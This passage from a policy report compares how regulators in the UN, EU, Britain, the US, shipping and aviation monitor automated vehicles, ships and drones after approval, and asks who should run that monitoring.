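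Some of the checks under No. 185 are still undefined. In September 2026, Britain gave the working group examples of requirements that have no specific assessment provisions, and of assessment provisions that match no requirement. Assessors in two countries might therefore check the same requirement differently, or one might not check it at all. Other countries have to recognise an approval once it is granted, so these differences affect them too. The UN forum aims to adopt its guidance document in March 2027, which should reduce the differences.

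Regulators also haven't settled how to handle software updates. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities oversee how a company manages its AI, including its training data, testing and changes, so they wouldn't have to re-approve each updated model. That would suit a shuttle with weekly updates. But the authority would be approving the procedure that produced each version, and the manufacturer's own monitoring would provide most of the evidence about how that version drives.

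Japan has asked the group to look at end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Investigators can learn little about why such a system made a decision, and they may be unable to reproduce the decision after a crash. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposed amendments. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, sensibly treats the rules as a beginning and not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

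### Europe's own tests

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, when it adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The Commission also has a legal duty to test and inspect vehicles "at its own expense", as quoted in the *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report* from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. This guards against relying too heavily on manufacturers, because they neither run these tests nor pay for them.

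The Joint Research Centre has begun to apply this expertise to driverless vehicles. With the testing company TÜV Rheinland, it assessed a prototype automated shuttle at a proving ground and published the data as *Low-Speed Automated Driving (LSAD) shuttle testing* (2026). Haugen would call both bodies verification organisations here, since they generated the evidence themselves. However, testing a single prototype on a closed site can't show how a fleet behaves after a year of updates.

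CERTAIN, a Commission-funded research project, is working on that later period. Ordinary cars in Europe undergo periodic technical inspections, which would find the shuttle's worn brakes but not a software update that makes it brake too late for cyclists. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that CERTAIN is developing a monitoring and reporting system to address such limits, but that assessing automated vehicles in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational". The system might supplement inspections, but no authority yet accepts its output in their place.

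### Britain's regulator in waiting

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government more responsibility for monitoring by requiring the transport secretary to arrange for monitoring of how authorised vehicles perform and to publish reports on the results. It also makes it a crime for companies to give false or misleading safety information. But Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, points out that much of the scheme still needs secondary legislation, including the detailed rules on monitoring vehicles in use. Gardner expects Britain to use the UN rules for technical approval and the Act for authorisation, licensing and enforcement.

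The fullest plan for the monitoring predates the Act. Perren, Balcombe and colleagues at TRL, a British transport research company, wrote it for the government in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022). They designed it for driverless pods and shuttles that carry up to 16 people at up to 20 miles an hour, though they intended it to work for other vehicles too. The ferry company's shuttle would fit that description well.

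Under this framework, a government regulator would set the minimum data that every vehicle must collect, and the manufacturer would add whatever monitoring its own safety case needs. The approval authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management before approval and periodically afterwards. The shuttle operator would write a second safety case for its route. The manufacturer and operator would then watch for unsafe events, and the manufacturer would investigate the causes.

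Some events would require an immediate report, including any collision that injures someone and any event showing that a safety case is no longer valid, even if nobody is hurt. For example, if the shuttle's safety case assumes that no cyclist approaches at more than 25 miles an hour, and its sensors record electric bicycles passing at 35, the manufacturer would have to tell the regulator at once. Other data would go into periodic reports, which the regulator would search for trends.

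Perren and colleagues recognise that a vehicle's recorder, which saves data when it detects an event, will miss some events, so they want additional ways to find those. They also recommend sanctions for companies that break the rules, and possible prosecution for those that mislead the regulator or withhold data. If a company followed the rules and its vehicles were still unsafe, the government would review whether the rules had caused the problem.

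The framework also considers what to compare automated vehicles with. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three possible safety standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and the average driver. None won majority support. Perren and colleagues suggest comparing driverless fleets with professional ones that already report collisions and near misses under voluntary schemes. This is better than comparing a shuttle with every car in the country, but one of the schemes they name is for construction traffic, and a 20-mile-an-hour shuttle should look safer than a fleet of tipper lorries regardless of how good its software is.

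### American crash reports

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet specifically covers automated driving. An NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes, and these reports are the main federal source of monitoring data. Before the order, the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the news, the police or companies that reported them voluntarily.

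NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the order's current form, in effect since June 2025. The agency dropped some types of crash that had seldom led it to investigate, but most crashes that were reportable before still are. It also no longer requires several companies to report the same crash, or a company with nothing to report to file a monthly report. These changes save work, but without monthly reports it is harder to tell a company that had no crashes from one that forgot to report them.

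From June through December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The reports evidently help the agency find faults. But they don't include mileage, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate, and a company can leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did.

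The order remains an enforcement tool, though NHTSA is drafting a rule to make the reporting a permanent part of its regulations. The agency has also applied for a three-year renewal of its clearance to collect the data, according to a NHTSA notice. In March 2026, it began work on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, such a standard must be objective, with tests that a manufacturer can use to check whether its vehicle passes. This approach is very different from the UN's safety case, and it may prove difficult for anything as varied as driving in traffic.

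NHTSA comes closest to continuous approval when it exempts unusual vehicles, such as those without steering wheels, from existing standards. Since June 2025, it has been able to attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them later. A shuttle might begin at low speed on one route and get permission for more as its software improves. The agency could also change the conditions in response to new safety problems. However, a driverless vehicle that meets the existing standards needs no exemption, so NHTSA cannot impose conditions on it this way.

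None of these road regimes lets monitoring replace an inspection, as the American track-inspection waiver does.

### Ships and aircraft

Classification societies use much of their existing approach for autonomous ships. Under DNV's guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, the owner describes exactly how the ship will operate, analyses what could go wrong and defines safe states for it to enter when it can't continue normally. The ferry, for example, might hold position away from the shipping lane. The owner and suppliers produce the documents and test results. DNV reviews them and sends surveyors to witness tests.

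DNV records its approval in class notations, which are labels on a ship's certificate. Its notations for autonomous ships distinguish functions such as navigation and engineering, and indicate how much the software does by itself. The ferry could therefore have a fully autonomous engine room while a person supervises its navigation. An authority could accept strong monitoring evidence about the engines without treating it as evidence about navigation. The notations are added to ordinary classification, so surveyors still visit the ship.

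The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is writing a code for autonomous ships. Under a timetable it set in 2025, it would adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, gather experience with it, and bring a mandatory version into force on 1 January 2032. The IMO began with cargo ships, so a passenger ferry on a domestic route would still need the approval of its national maritime authority.

In aviation, the standard ASTM F3269 gives a runtime monitor a more direct role. It describes how to use software that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network that plans a drone's route. A simpler monitor checks whether the drone is still within safe limits. If the drone is about to leave them, a switch hands control to a recovery function, which might turn it round or land it. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function by conventional methods.

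The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose a drone flies towards a forbidden area at 20 metres a second. The monitor and switch take up to two seconds to respond, and the drone then needs 50 metres to turn. If its position reading can be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor must act when the reading puts the boundary no closer than:

20 × 2 + 50 + 10 = 100 metres

An aviation authority can check this calculation, test the monitor and examine the recovery function without understanding the neural network. The applicant still has to persuade the authority that the approach suits the particular aircraft. Once the authority accepts this, the verified monitor replaces some of the verification that the neural network would otherwise need. The evidence comes mostly from tests and analysis before flight, not from records of past flights, so it doesn't depend on the maker reporting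 its own failures honestly. The approach works best for dangers that engineers can define simply, such as crossing a boundary on a map.

### Who should run the monitoring?

Manufacturers have good arguments for running the monitoring themselves. They have access to every signal, and they have expertise that an outside body would need years to build for each make of vehicle and might have to rebuild after a major update.

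Manufacturers can also act faster than authorities. Suppose a faulty update makes the shuttle stop dangerously once in every 1,000 trips. A fleet of 200 shuttles, each making 50 trips a day, would have ten dangerous stops a day. A manufacturer that noticed on the first day could restore the old software that night. If an authority had to learn of the problem from a monthly report, about 300 dangerous stops would happen first. This is a strong reason to require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, even if others monitor them too.

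It is a weaker reason to let manufacturers monitor alone, given how Volkswagen and Cruise treated their regulators. Each manufacturer also sees only its own vehicles. If five makes of shuttle all have trouble with the same new type of electric scooter, each maker might dismiss its handful of cases as bad luck. An authority with data from all five could see the pattern. The UN group's priorities for 2027 include provisions for exchanging information about traffic scenarios, which could help.

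GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a British proposal to let authorities approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle that carries it, as they already do with lights and tyres. This would make outside checks easier to organise, because an authority could audit the software supplier once instead of repeating the assessment for every vehicle that uses the system. But the British paper acknowledges that the supplier and vehicle maker might withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

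An authority could run a much smaller monitoring programme alongside the manufacturer's. If it put its own cameras and recorders on five of the 200 shuttles, it would record one of the faulty update's dangerous stops about every four days, often enough to test whether the manufacturer is reporting honestly and completely. If a fault caused only ten dangerous events a year across the fleet, the same five shuttles would record one about every four years. The authority would have to find such faults through police reports, complaints and deliberate tests.

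| Regime | Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Who checks | Effect on inspection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Approval authority or designated assessor | Adds to assessment before sale | Template official; Regulation No. 185 open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| EU market surveillance | European Commission, through its own tests | European Commission | The tests are themselves a check on manufacturers | Adds to approval | In force |
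| Britain, with TRL's proposed framework | Manufacturer and operator | Manufacturer investigates events; regulator studies trends | Regulator and approval authority | Adds to approval | Act passed; detailed monitoring rules pending |
| US crash reporting | Manufacturers and operators | NHTSA | NHTSA, through follow-up and investigations | Adds to self-certification | In force; permanent rule in preparation |
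| DNV rules for autonomous ships | Owner and suppliers | Owner and suppliers, then DNV | DNV and the flag state | Adds to surveys | In use; IMO plans a mandatory code for 2032 |
| ASTM F3269 for aircraft | Onboard monitor | The monitor, during flight | Aviation authority, mainly before flight | Replaces some verification of complex software | Available; needs acceptance for each aircraft |
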